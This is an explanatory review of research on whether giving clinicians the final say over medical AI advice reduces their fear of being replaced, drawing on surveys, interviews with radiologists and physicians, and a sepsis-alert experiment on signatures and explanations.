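# Does leaving the final decision to clinicians make medical AI feel less like a replacement? The evidence

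## What it means for AI to leave the decision to a clinician, and how threat is measured

Medical artificial intelligence includes software that reads scans, estimates a patient's risk of falling ill, recommends treatments and drafts notes. Much of it consists of clinical decision support systems, which give clinicians predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Older systems apply rules that experts took from clinical guidelines. Newer ones learn from large collections of patient records, and their users often see the inputs and outputs but not the steps between. *Clinician acceptance of complex clinical decision support systems for treatment allocation* (Jansen-Kosterink, van Velsen and Cabrita, 2021) lists this opacity among the usual barriers to uptake. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025)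 cites several recent reviews in which fear of losing autonomy also kept physicians from accepting AI.

Hospitals and developers often promise that the AI will advise and the clinician will decide. Under this promise, clinicians have final decision authority, or "the last word", which is the right to settle a diagnosis or treatment after seeing the AI's advice. One reason for the promise is ethical. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), by ethicists at the University of Tübingen, describes a wide consensus that AI should support human decisions in individual care and never replace them. The paper defends the physician's freedom to decide only because it serves the patient, and accepts limits on it wherever another means would serve the patient better.

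The other, psychological reason is that AI should feel less like a replacement if the clinician keeps the last word. This could be wrong even if the ethical argument is right, because a doctor might decide every case and still expect the job to disappear. Testing the claim requires defining both phrases, since "keeping the last word" describes several different ways of working and "feeling replaced" tends to be confused with other feelings.

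### One patient, four arrangements

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman has a urinary catheter and a slight fever two days after bowel surgery. Her hospital uses software to watch for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that calls for early antibiotics. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, 2025) cites German hospital statistics in which 41.7% of patients with hospital-acquired sepsis died in hospital. The study's experiment used a fictitious sepsis system, and the woman's alert follows that design. The ward screen shows her name, age, diagnosis, bed and risk percentage, with a warning that she is likely to develop sepsis within 48 hours.

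Suppose the software only advises. Along with its alert, it may show the laboratory values and vital signs behind the score and suggest changing the catheter. The ward doctor then examines the woman and decides whether to order blood cultures, start an antibiotic, or treat a slight fever as ordinary after surgery.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a sepsis workflow at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system, where alerts go to a physician assistant who typically covers 200 patients in a shift and can check on only some of them. In the version the hospital was considering, a patient whose risk score passes a threshold triggers an alert, which makes a check more likely. Other clinicians can still notice a sick patient on their own. The physician assistant therefore has full authority over each patient at the bedside, but the score and threshold strongly influence which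 patients the assistant sees.

Timing also matters, even though the doctor makes the final decision either way. An alert is a first opinion if it arrives before the doctor has judged the case, and a second opinion if it appears only afterward. When the alert comes first, the doctor forms a view with the machine's answer already in mind.

The software can also write the plan, for example by preparing orders for a new catheter, microbiological tests and an antibiotic for the doctor to sign. Half of the scenarios in Ackerhans's experiment included a step of this sort, in which the doctor was asked to sign to acknowledge the risk prediction and confirm the planned measures. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* describes a similar "advisory" level, where the AI's proposals take effect only if the clinician approves them. The doctor formally keeps the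 same authority as before and can edit or reject the plan, but doing so takes more work than signing it, and the signature puts the doctor's name to the result. If the doctor always approves, having the final decision may mean little. This arrangement also leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Under selective deferral, the software settles some cases itself and passes the rest to a clinician. The hospital might let it close every case below a certain risk with no human review. If the woman scores high, a doctor sees her alert and decides as usual. If the software misreads a blood result and scores her low, no doctor reviews her case. Whoever sets the cutoff makes part of the decision in advance, possibly without the ward doctor's input. The alerts at NewYork-Presbyterian also depend on a threshold, but the software there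 doesn't decide the case of a patient who falls below it; her doctor just gets no prompt.

Finally, the software may act alone, so that it orders the antibiotic and the infusion begins without a doctor's approval. The doctor's control then depends on how the treatment can be stopped. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes American clinicians use for billing, sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous kinds in *CPT Appendix S*. In the wording that preceded a revision accepted in May 2026, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* splits the autonomous kind into three levels. At Level II, the AI starts treatment but alerts the physician, who has an opportunity to override it. At Level III, it starts treatment and the physician must take the initiative to contest it. The doctor treating the woman on the ward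 would receive a message about the antibiotic at Level II, but at Level III would have to come across it in her chart. The survey in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) includes separate questions for clinicians on whether AI agents should prescribe without a clinician's sign-off for medically complex patients and for everyone else.

At Level I of the AMA's autonomous category, the AI only offers options, and a physician or other qualified professional must act to carry them out. This is close to what the dental framework labels advisory. A system called "autonomous" can therefore leave the final decision to a clinician, so the label alone doesn't show who decides. The common term "human-AI teaming" is even less specific, because it covers any arrangement in which clinicians and AI both contribute to a task. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting several things separately, including who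 sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

### Four feelings that studies tend to merge

The doctor reading the woman's alert could react to it in several ways, and the reactions need not go together.

Perceived replacement is the belief or fear that AI will take over one's job, specialty or core tasks. It concerns future employment, so a doctor may find an AI alert helpful today and still suspect that the hospital will need fewer doctors in ten years.

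Professional identity threat is the feeling that a technology undermines one's professional expertise, status or control. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, adopt a definition from organisational research, in which an identity threat is an experience that a person interprets as possible harm to the worth or meaning of an identity, or to the ability to live it out. People can feel this even when their jobs are secure. The narrative review *Exploring the role of professional identity in the implementation* describes a physician who complained that a system's recommendation "makes me feel useless". It also describes junior doctors who mostly accepted a system's advice but had to override it when senior colleagues chose a different antibiotic. The senior doctors saw a threat to their authority over the juniors.

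Clinical autonomy is a clinician's control over diagnosis, treatment and how others judge the care. Walter and Lopez, whose 2008 study of physicians and information technology produced a widely used questionnaire, define professional autonomy more broadly, as control over the conditions, processes, procedures or content of one's work. The Tübingen ethicists distinguish the autonomy of the individual physician from that of the profession, which regulates some of its own affairs and sets its own standards. They say that to exercise autonomy when using AI, a physician needs enough information about the system and its output, enough skill to use that output in a decision, and the freedom to depart from it for good reason. A formal right to make the final decision secures only that freedom, and perhaps not all of it. A doctor who doesn't know why a patient's score is high can overrule it, but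 has little basis for doing so.

Trust in AI is the willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Doctors who distrust an AI system do not necessarily fear being replaced by it. A doctor who thinks the sepsis software is poor has less reason to fear that it will take over. Liu, Lin and Ko (2025), in *Exploring the impact of AI technostress on physicians' job insecurity and performance*, surveyed 400 physicians in three Taiwanese hospitals and expected those who found their hospital's AI reliable to feel more secure in their jobs. Instead, those physicians tended to feel less secure. The correlation was weak (0.21), and a survey taken at one moment cannot show causation, but the result is evidence against treating trust as the opposite of feeling replaceable.

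Psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service also gave distrust and threats to their professional identity as distinct reasons for avoiding generative AI. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) sorted written answers from 146 of them by reason. Thirty-six mentioned lack of trust, often after seeing the software invent things, and 36 mentioned identity threats, such as losing skills or feeling that using AI was cheating. The same person could be counted in both groups.

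Unlike all of these, reliance is a behaviour. It refers to whether the clinician follows the advice, changes a decision because of it, or overrides it. A doctor under time pressure may rely on a score without trusting it.

### The part of autonomy that the last word protects

In 1986, Schulz and Harrison compared the autonomy of physicians in West Germany, Great Britain and the United States and divided it into seven components, three social and economic and four clinical. Grosser and colleagues use the same seven to sort research on AI. The right-hand column below applies them to the promise that clinicians will make the final decision, to help show how much that promise covers.

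| Component | Limits that Schulz and Harrison had in mind | What keeping the last word does for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of specialty and place of practice | Market conditions, bureaucracy, access to training | Nothing directly |
| Control over earnings | Fee schedules, salaries, caps on workload or income | Nothing directly |
| Control over the nature and volume of tasks | Managers, contracts, shared resources | Little: a doctor can decide every case without choosing how many there are |
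| Acceptance of patients | Rules tied to area, specialty or insurance | Little: software may sort the patients beforehand |
| Control over diagnosis and treatment | Budgets, protocols, limits on tests and prescriptions | Protects it directly |
| Control over the evaluation of care | Peer review, audit, comparison of outcomes | Mixed: the person who decides is also the person others will judge |
| Control over other professionals | Limits on directing staff or on detailed instructions in referrals | Some, where colleagues would otherwise follow the software |

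Leaving the final decision to clinicians mainly concerns their control over diagnosis and treatment. Grosser and colleagues also use that category for the view, common among the physicians in their review, that doctors should remain the final authority. They put the fear of replacement under choice of specialty and place of practice, because a physician replaced by AI no longer has that choice.

A hospital can keep its promise to leave the final decision to clinicians and still need fewer of them. If the software that drafts the sepsis plan halves the time each decision takes, one doctor can sign for twice as many patients, and the hospital can roster fewer doctors. The remaining doctors still have a genuine last word over every patient. The promise covers only who makes each decision, so a clinician who understands this could believe the promise entirely and be no less worried about being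 replaced.

Grosser and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed definition of physician autonomy. When two studies report that AI threatens it, one may have measured autonomy over treatment decisions and the other autonomy over workload.

### What the questionnaires capture

Researchers measure most of these feelings by having people rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", usually on a scale of 1 to 5, and averaging the ratings. Some do this in ordinary surveys, and others in vignette experiments, where participants respond to written cases with one or more features varied at random. Ackerhans, for instance, gave 292 people, nearly all medical students, one of eight versions of the sepsis system. The statements below come from scales used with clinicians.

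| What the researchers set out to measure | Sample statement | What agreement expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to professional autonomy | "Using the Back-UP system will decrease my control over clinical decisions" | Less say over patient care |
| Threat to professional recognition | "physicians may have a lower professional status" | Loss of standing for the profession |
| Threat to professional capabilities | "physicians may have less control over ordering patient tests" | Loss of influence over the work itself |
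| Self-threat | "makes me feel less competent" | Damage to one's own self-image |
| Job insecurity | "I am not sure if I can keep my job" | Fear of losing one's post |
| Trust | "The tool is very reliable" | Confidence in the system |

The autonomy statement comes from a version of Walter and Lopez's scale that Jansen-Kosterink and colleagues adapted for a system that recommends back pain treatments. Three of the scale's six statements concern control over clinical decisions, discretion over patient care and control over each step of that care. The other three concern monitoring by people who do not provide care, control over scarce resources, and whether the system benefits the medical profession as a whole.

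Jansen-Kosterink and colleagues showed 98 Dutch clinicians an animation of the system, then checked whether answers to the six statements moved together, as they should if all six measure the same thing. The answers did not, so the team dropped the statements about the profession, scarce resources and monitoring, and kept the three about control over care. Ackerhans ran a similar check with the sepsis system and kept four of the six.

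This pruning makes the scale less useful for testing the claim about replacement, because the Dutch version measures little more than how far clinicians think they have lost the final say. Suppose half the participants in an experiment read that the physician makes the final decision, and then rate whether the system reduces their control over decisions. A lower "threat" score in that half would show that they had read the text and believed it. It would show almost nothing about their fear for their jobs, because none of the six original statements mentions jobs or replacement.

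Jussupow and colleagues measured threat more broadly. They gave medical students and physicians a description of a general-purpose system with the invented name Sherlock, and they divided professional identity threat into two dimensions. Threats to professional recognition concern expertise and status, including the physician's place in the hospital hierarchy. Threats to professional capabilities concern autonomy, influence over decisions and resources, and the role of caring for patients. They measured self-threat separately, with statements in the first person. This distinction matters because most of the professional statements are about what may happen to "physicians", and a doctor close to retirement might expect the profession to lose standing without feeling personally threatened.

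Only one of the twelve professional statements expresses the fear that AI could replace certain specialisations. It is one of the five recognition statements, and averaging can hide a doctor's answer to it. A doctor who fully agreed with it (5) and fully disagreed with the other eleven (1 each) would average 1.8 on recognition and about 1.3 across all twelve. A researcher who read only the averages would place this doctor among the least threatened.

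The dimensions of identity threat are also less distinct in the data than in theory. Scores for recognition and capabilities correlated at 0.64 in the Jussupow study. Pye and colleagues combined statements on professional capabilities from the Jussupow scale and Walter and Lopez's scale with the self-threat statements, and surveyed 201 psychology professionals. Threat to capabilities and self-threat scored 0.77 on an index where values near 1 mean that two measures cannot be told apart. Each was linked to a weaker intention to use generative AI when analysed alone, but neither showed a reliable link when they were analysed together. Pye and colleagues suggest treating identity threat as one overall reaction until better instruments exist.

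Even scales that share the name "identity threat" can use different statements. For *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) wrote six new ones based on the psychological theory that people need to feel distinctive, consistent over time, worthy and capable. An average of 2.5 on their measure therefore does not mean the same thing as 2.5 on the Jussupow scale. Among the 158 medical students and clinicians in the study, those who expected more practical benefits from AI did not report less threat.

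Trust scales have a longer history in research on automation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) recommends a set of statements that largely overlap with older scales, and Ackerhans adapted eight of them for the sepsis system. People rate whether they feel confident in the tool, find it predictable and reliable, and feel safe relying on it. Another statement is that the tool can do the task better than a novice human. Agreeing with it counts as trust, but a first-year resident who agrees also concedes being replaceable to some extent. Jansen-Kosterink and colleagues instead measured trust as beliefs about the system's benevolence, integrity and competence.

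All of these scales record what people report. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from behaviour, and finds that perceived trust has received more attention. Demonstrated trust is close to reliance, and a change in either kind of trust does not establish a change in the other.

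Some studies measure fear of replacement directly. Liu and colleagues had their Taiwanese physicians rate three statements about losing their jobs, separately from three about AI making their skills and judgment matter less. The two scores correlated strongly, at 0.61, but each accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in the other, so many physicians feel diminished without fearing for their jobs, or the reverse. The job statements don't mention AI, so a doctor at a hospital in financial trouble might agree with all three. *Artificial intelligence anxiety and its association with willingness to receive AI-related training* used the AI Anxiety Scale with nurses, and job replacement is one of that scale's four dimensions. A plain question also works, as in a survey cited by Pye and colleagues in which 38% of psychologists worried that AI might make some or all of their duties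 obsolete.

Participants in the Ackerhans experiment had a low average threat score, 1.9 out of 5, but they were rating a particular system in a particular scenario. They mostly rejected the idea that one sepsis alert would take control away from them. None of the threat statements covered what they expected hospitals to buy next, how many doctors those hospitals would then employ, or whether radiology was still a sensible career choice. About 95% of the participants were students, who had yet to choose a specialty.

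## What physicians say the last word protects

The main reason to expect that promising clinicians the final decision will work comes from outside medicine. In experiments published in 2018, the behavioural researchers Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to make forecasts, such as how students would score on a standardised test, and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People who could adjust the model's forecasts chose the model more often than people who had to accept them unchanged, and were more satisfied with the process. How far they could adjust the forecasts made little difference, so people seemed to want some control over the algorithm, but not necessarily much.

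In a hospital, this would mean that doctors accept software more readily when they can overrule it, even if they seldom do. But the experiments tested whether forecasters would use a model that wasn't about to take over their occupation, so they didn't test whether control reduces fear of replacement.

### What the polls show

Sermo, which runs an online network for physicians, polled 116 American clinicians on its own platform in July 2026. According to Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, 99% agreed that physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted clinical recommendations. Asked for the most important safeguard before AI recommendations are used in patient care, 53% chose mandatory physician review and 20% chose regulatory oversight.

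Sermo collected all the answers within five hours on one day, and two of the seven groups it polled were nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although its write-up calls the respondents physicians. The exact percentages deserve little weight. Other answers in the same poll also make the demand look less absolute. Only 42% said a physician should always review AI recommendations before patients see them, while 49% would let patients receive them directly in low-risk or very specific circumstances and 9% would allow it in most situations.

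eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* contrasts the poll with an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, whose authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. A doctor who follows this dispute may believe that the hospital will leave decisions to clinicians this year but doubt that it will in ten years, and the promise can calm a fear about the future only if clinicians expect it to last.

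The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February for its much larger *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), but the published results include nothing on who should have the final say over a patient or on fear of being replaced. The closest question was about adopting AI tools in the physician's own practice, where 55% wanted to be consulted and 30% wanted to be responsible. A doctor could have a say in which tools the practice adopts without having the last word over patients, or the other way round.

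Physicians do not seem to guard all their clinical work. When the AMA asked how AI could affect physicians' wellbeing and burnout, 70% selected "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks", which the AMA presents as an expected benefit. In the same survey, 37% of physicians felt more excited than concerned about AI, and 40% felt equally excited and concerned.

Neither survey shows that having the last word makes anyone less afraid. Sermo's question can't show it because all but one person gave the same answer, which leaves no group whose fears could be compared with everyone else's. A physician might also insist on final authority for the patient's safety, out of pride, or because the law will hold the physician liable anyway, and still be just as worried about the job market.

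### Why physicians want it

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons. In *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022), 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium read about four clinical situations and sorted 30 statements describing what an imagined decision support system might do. They thought aloud as they sorted, and the researchers analysed the recordings. Few of the physicians had used such a system.

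Almost all the physicians wanted to keep final responsibility, but for different reasons. Some wanted to stay in control, and one didn't want the system "to order me around". Others wanted to understand what was going on, and were willing to follow the system if it gave them enough information. Others cited their professional autonomy. Physicians often gave more than one of these reasons.

The physicians asked for modest control. According to Van Cauwenberge and colleagues, they wanted to feel in charge, to have a general idea of why the system suggested something, and to be able to overrule it. Feeling in control mattered more to them than how much control they had, much as it did for the forecasters. Several preferred a system that made physicians give a reason before overruling it, to stop colleagues from making unsafe choices.

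Yet these same physicians worried about being replaced. At some point in the interview, almost all of them considered the possibility that their job would be fully automated, and they disliked it even assuming the AI would perform well. "In that case we should just go home," one said. Their language became more emotional and less formal when they talked about this.

The physicians mostly felt threatened when the software took over tasks they saw as the core of their work, above all diagnosis and the choice of therapy. They were happy to give up administrative work. Where they drew the line depended on their own job. One surgeon expected AI to take over diagnosis and therapy but thought it "impossible" to automate surgery.

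This is a problem for the promise because software can take over a core task without taking the last word. When sepsis software drafts the plan and the doctor only signs it, the software has already done much of the reasoning that physicians in Ghent described as the heart of their profession. Judging by their account, they would probably find this more threatening than software that only sorts laboratory results, although the physician has the last word in both cases.

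### Keeping decisions and losing authority

Radiology provides the clearest evidence that having the last word protects only part of what physicians value. Lombi and Rossero (2023), in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists*, interviewed 12 Italian radiologists in the second half of 2021, all from departments that were testing and using AI.

Most saw no threat to their decisions. They described the software as a second reader, or compared it to automatic transmission, which changes the gears while the driver still drives. They said the software can't take into account that an odd-looking X-ray is normal for someone who had lung surgery ten years ago. One radiologist said his autonomy was complete because he signed the report and could never use "the computer told me" as an excuse. Only one thought AI reduced autonomy, and he accepted the loss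 in exchange for fewer errors. Almost none expected AI to replace them in the near future.

The radiologists worried that other doctors might start to read images themselves if software marked the suspicious spots. Normally, a radiologist's report tells the surgeon or ward doctor what an image means. One interviewee had already warned a colleague not to be a "DIY-radiologist". Lombi and Rossero describe this as a threat to radiologists' professional and epistemic authority, meaning their standing as the people whose reading of an image others accept.

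A surgeon might see that software has outlined a nodule on a chest scan and book the operation before the radiologist's report arrives. The software would not have overruled anyone, and the radiologist would still have the last word on the report, but the report would no longer determine what happens to the patient. A hospital that had promised "the clinician will decide" would have kept its promise, because the surgeon is a clinician. The promise doesn't specify which clinician decides, and that matters a great deal to a specialist whose job is to advise other clinicians.

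The radiologists answered this threat by stressing that they are doctors who interpret the whole clinical picture, not technicians who describe images. They also presented skill with AI as a new source of prestige, which could set them apart from other clinicians and from radiologists who don't use it. Lombi and Rossero read such statements as "boundary work", a profession's effort to mark off its territory. If they are right, a radiologist who says that AI will never replace radiologists is partly defending the profession, so the statement is weak evidence of how safe that person feels. The sample probably also leans towards optimism, because the researchers had trouble recruiting sceptics.

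Most of the AI that the Italians discussed was still in testing. In *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch studied two Danish hospitals that already used AI routinely. In 2022 and 2023, they observed and repeatedly interviewed 14 radiologists and radiographers (the staff who take the images).

At one hospital, two radiologists had independently read every breast screening image. AI then replaced one of the two in low-risk cases. The head of department insisted that responsibility for the result was "always the doctor's and the doctor's alone". Management, however, aimed to save radiologists' time by needing one fewer per screening. A hospital can therefore leave the decision with a doctor and still need less of doctors' work.

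The radiologists there disagreed about what it meant for them. One called the AI a kind of colleague. Another welcomed it as a first reader because it seemed safer than junior radiologists. A third, with over 30 years of experience, feared that the AI would one day be able to validate the radiologist's reading. The software would then take over the profession's authority, and the doctor would keep only the responsibility, as a "machinist serving the NT-AI" (the study's abbreviation for AI built for one narrow task). Two radiologists could imagine the AI handling the whole screening process, perhaps without human radiologists, even though they worked under a rule that gave a doctor the final decision.

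The other hospital used AI to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Radiographers passed the result to the patient and arranged the next step. In one early case, a senior radiographer thought the AI was wrong, and a radiologist agreed. The radiographer went against the protocol and sent the patient for a further scan, but later regretted it because the project was meant to save resources. A manager of the project said that the radiographers decide what to do but "do not make the assessment". The protocol expected them to base their decisions on the software's assessment.

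In Galsgaard and Buch's view, humans still made the decisions, and staff developed a new kind of expertise in knowing when to trust, question or override the AI, rather than simply losing power. Their evidence supports this, but the radiologist who feared becoming a machinist had a different worry, that the decisions he or she still made would stop carrying authority.

### Wanting the final say while fearing replacement

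Physicians elsewhere have also both demanded the last word and feared replacement. A scoping review by Grosser and colleagues found only seven qualitative studies on AI and physician autonomy. Participants in three of them agreed that physicians should remain the final authority, and physicians in three feared becoming redundant. One of the seven, a study of stroke care in Germany and Switzerland, found both views.

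The review also gives reasons physicians may worry less about AI, but they mostly concern what AI can do rather than who decides. Participants in two studies argued that AI won't replace physicians because it lacks empathy or because full autonomy is unrealistic, at least for now. Radiologists in two studies thought their work too varied to automate easily. These reasons could weaken as the technology improves, even if physicians keep the same formal authority. In another study, on antibiotic prescribing in India and Singapore, physicians thought AI wouldn't harm their autonomy as long as using it was voluntary. Choosing whether to use AI is a separate kind of control, since a doctor may have the last word on every patient and still be required to use the software.

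The review offers limited evidence about current systems because nearly all of the physicians spoke before ChatGPT appeared. Three of the seven studies finished collecting data before the end of 2020, and only one reported collecting any after 2021. Only the Italian study deliberately recruited people who had worked with medical AI.

Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven physicians at two German hospitals in the summer of 2024 for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*. All had used KINBIOTICS, a system that helps doctors choose antibiotics for patients with sepsis. All seven said that AI should not replace physicians as clinical decision-makers, and most expected no loss of autonomy.

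Some physicians expected hospital administrators or insurers to press doctors to follow the AI to save money. A few said they would doubt their own competence if the AI disagreed with them, and some feared that doctors would lose skills. One thought that with AI-driven, guideline-based treatment "much of what we do will no longer be necessary", and that money was at stake.

The interviews lasted only 14 to 34 minutes and were mainly meant to test the questions, which didn't fully work. Grosser and colleagues had meant to cover all seven components of physician autonomy, but the answers produced no theme on choice of specialty, the component under which the earlier review had placed replacement. The physicians talked instead about whether they would like to work somewhere that used AI. They also switched between discussing KINBIOTICS and AI in general. Their calm about autonomy is therefore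 better evidence about control over treatment than about the future of their jobs.

### Students feel more threatened than physicians

Researchers can use questionnaires to compare people who already make clinical decisions with people who don't yet. In the survey that Jussupow and colleagues ran from 2017 to 2019, the Sherlock system leaves the decision entirely to the physician. The physician presses a button in the patient's record, receives a page of ranked treatment options, and chooses.

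Participants still reported moderate threat, and the 164 medical students reported more of it than the 42 physicians.

| Average score | Students | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to professional recognition (1–5) | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| Threat to professional capabilities (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.72 |
| Self-threat (1–6) | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| Resistance to the system (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.13 |

The paper gives the p-value for the difference in capabilities as 0.80 in the text and 0.01 in a table. The table's test statistic matches 0.01, so the difference is probably real.

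In written comments, one student expected computers to replace physicians and leave them with an assistant's job. Another predicted that a physician would become "someone who operates a machine". The experienced Danish radiologist used almost the same image after working with real software. These comments show that describing a system as advisory doesn't remove the fear. We can't tell whether it reduces the fear, because nobody read a version in which Sherlock made the decision, and that version might have been more threatening. The researchers also wrote the description to make the system look powerful enough to be threatening.

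Moldt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany between November 2024 and February 2025. Both groups expected practical benefits from AI, such as faster diagnosis and earlier detection of problems, and rated these at about 3.96 on average on a 5-point scale. But the students scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on identity threat, a fairly large gap that remained after the researchers adjusted for age and previous experience with AI.

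Moldt and colleagues predicted that people with higher hopes for AI would feel less threatened by it, but the link was weak and could easily be due to chance (standardised coefficient −0.14, p = 0.11). People who considered AI important in more areas of medicine didn't feel reliably less threatened either. The researchers caution that hopes and threat may still be related, because the sample was modest and the measure of importance was unreliable. At a minimum, a person can expect AI to improve medicine and still feel that it undermines them as a professional.

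On the threat scale, participants agreed most that AI will require doctors to keep updating their skills to stay relevant (3.93 out of 5). They agreed less that AI would reduce their confidence in their clinical skills (3.14) or make medical expertise less unique (2.82). The other statements concerned AI errors, patients' trust and professional reputation. None of the six covered who should make decisions or whether the person expected to lose a job.

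In the second phase, a separate group of 68 clinicians from a course on medical teaching each read one of three cases, assigned by day of birth. In one, an AI in intensive care recommended a treatment that departed from clinical guidelines. In another, an emergency team disagreed with an AI under time pressure. In the third, an oncologist and patient considered an individualised recommendation that guidelines didn't support.

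Clinicians cared strongly about explanations in every case, though less in the emergency (3.92 out of 5) than in intensive care (4.47) or oncology (4.54). They rated responsibility 4.33 on average and trustworthiness 3.22. Neither rating differed reliably between cases, but with about 23 people per case, the study could detect only large differences. When asked to weigh these concerns against each other, clinicians agreed most with putting an explanation ahead of trust, for example by refusing to follow advice they didn't understand. They therefore wanted more than the freedom to refuse. Phase two didn't measure identity threat, so it can't show whether explanations or clear responsibility make clinicians feel safer.

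One possible reason for the students' greater fear is that they don't have the last word yet. The promise lets a practising physician keep it, but offers a student only a role that may have changed by the time the student qualifies. Students also have to choose a specialty, and a wrong guess about AI could affect decades of their careers. Neither study tested this explanation, and students differ from physicians in many other ways. Moldt and colleagues suggest that students may be more sensitive because they are still forming a professional identity.

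### No comparison of who decides

None of these studies randomly varied who makes the final decision. Moldt and colleagues came closest to a randomised design, but they varied the clinical situation, and in all three cases the AI advised and people decided. The studies therefore can't compare fear among people who have the last word with fear among people who don't.

Most participants were also judging software they had never used. The interviews with people who had experience of medical AI, in Italy, Denmark and Germany, cover only 33 people, some of them radiographers. People may fear an imagined system more than a real one with visible flaws. Or they may fear it less, because they can't foresee that the software will change who reads the images or how many readers a hospital needs.

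Fear of replacement could also lead physicians to insist on the last word. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues noticed that when physicians in Ghent described the roles that belong to a physician, including final responsibility, they were almost always reacting to what they saw as encroachment by the AI. If that is common, the physicians who insist most firmly on final authority may be the most afraid. Surveys would then show a link between wanting the last word and greater fear, even though granting it might help. To test whether it helps, researchers would have to describe the same software to two randomly assigned groups of physicians, give the physician the final decision in only one version, and ask both groups about their jobs and standing as well as their control over treatment.

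## Signing for the AI's advice: responsibility and threat

A clinician who makes the final decision is usually also responsible for the result. One of the Italian radiologists saw this responsibility as proof of autonomy, while one of the Danish radiologists saw it as a burden that might remain after the authority was gone. Responsibility can also change while authority stays the same. For example, a hospital can ask doctors to sign for every AI recommendation or for none, and leave them equally free to refuse the advice.

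### What a required signature does

Ackerhans tested this with the fictitious sepsis system. The experiment ran in Germany from late 2022 to summer 2023, and the analysis covers 292 people: 278 medical students, 8 physicians and 6 nursing professionals. Each participant saw one of eight versions of the system, chosen at random, with each of three features present or absent, and then rated trust and identity threat.

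| Feature | Version with it | Version without it | Effect on trust | Effect on threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Patient data behind the score, such as laboratory values and vital signs | The score alone | +0.508 (P < .001) | +0.351 (P = .02) |
| Detailed advice | Specific steps, such as changing the catheter, and a link to the German sepsis guideline | A general call for prevention | +0.262 (P = .009) | −0.072 (P = .54) |
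| Signature | A request to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned measures | An instruction to examine another patient | +0.024 (P = .81) | +0.339 (P = .004) |

The paper labels these effects β, but they appear to be differences in points on the 1-to-5 scales. Requiring a signature raised participants' sense of threat to their own position by about a third of a point, although it transferred no decisions to the AI. It did not change their trust in the AI.

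Ackerhans had predicted this, partly because a signature makes the doctor a co-author of advice whose data and accuracy the doctor can't check. The signature also leaves a record that managers, insurers and lawyers can use. The experiment can't separate these reasons from each other, or from irritation at extra paperwork.

Participants who got detailed advice reported no more threat than those who got only an alert, and slightly less in a raw comparison. This result is more surprising because, judging by the physicians in Ghent, detailed advice should bother people more. But the advice consisted of standard preventive steps, and a doctor might react differently to software that chose between two antibiotics.

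### How an explanation can raise trust and threat together

Ackerhans also analysed the explanation on its own, to separate the effect it might have on threat through trust from any other effect. People who saw an explanation trusted the system 0.465 points more than people who didn't, and each extra point of trust went with 0.156 points less threat. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in threat of about 0.073 points through trust.

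Among people with the same level of trust, however, those who saw an explanation reported 0.138 points more threat. This is the direct effect, and it pulls the other way:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on trust × link between trust and threat)

0.065 ≈ 0.138 + (0.465 × −0.156)

The total, 0.065 points, is tiny and could easily be due to chance (P = .43). An explanation made people trust the software considerably more but left them feeling about as threatened as before.

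Ackerhans assigned the explanations at random but couldn't assign trust, so the link between trust and threat in this calculation is only a correlation. Trust may make people feel safer, or people who already feel secure in their profession may find it easier to trust a machine. In the second case, a hospital wouldn't reduce threat by raising trust.

The same evidence can raise both trust and identity threat, because trust is a judgment about the system and identity threat is a judgment about oneself in comparison with it. Suppose the sepsis alert for the woman with the catheter lists her temperature, her white cell count, the recent surgery and the number of days since the catheter went in. The doctor can see that the score rests on sensible grounds, which is a reason to trust it, but also that the software picked out the same signs a good clinician would have, and did so first. A bare percentage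 gives the doctor less reason for either reaction.

The direct effect of explanation on threat is 0.351 in the table but 0.138 in this calculation. The 0.351 comes from a model in which the effect of an explanation can depend on the other two features, so it describes what happened when Ackerhans added an explanation to the barest version, with general advice and no signature. The 0.138 is closer to an average over all the versions and isn't statistically significant (P = .12).

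The 0.339-point increase in threat from signing also probably applies only to people who saw no explanation. Across all participants, the raw correlation between signature and threat was 0.122, equivalent to a difference of about 0.17 points. If signing added 0.34 points in the half of the sample without an explanation, it must have added almost nothing in the other half. By this rough reconstruction, adding either an explanation or a signature to a bare alert raised threat by about a third of a point, and adding both raised it no further. A bare alert leaves all the thinking to the doctor and commits the doctor to nothing, which may be why people found it less threatening.

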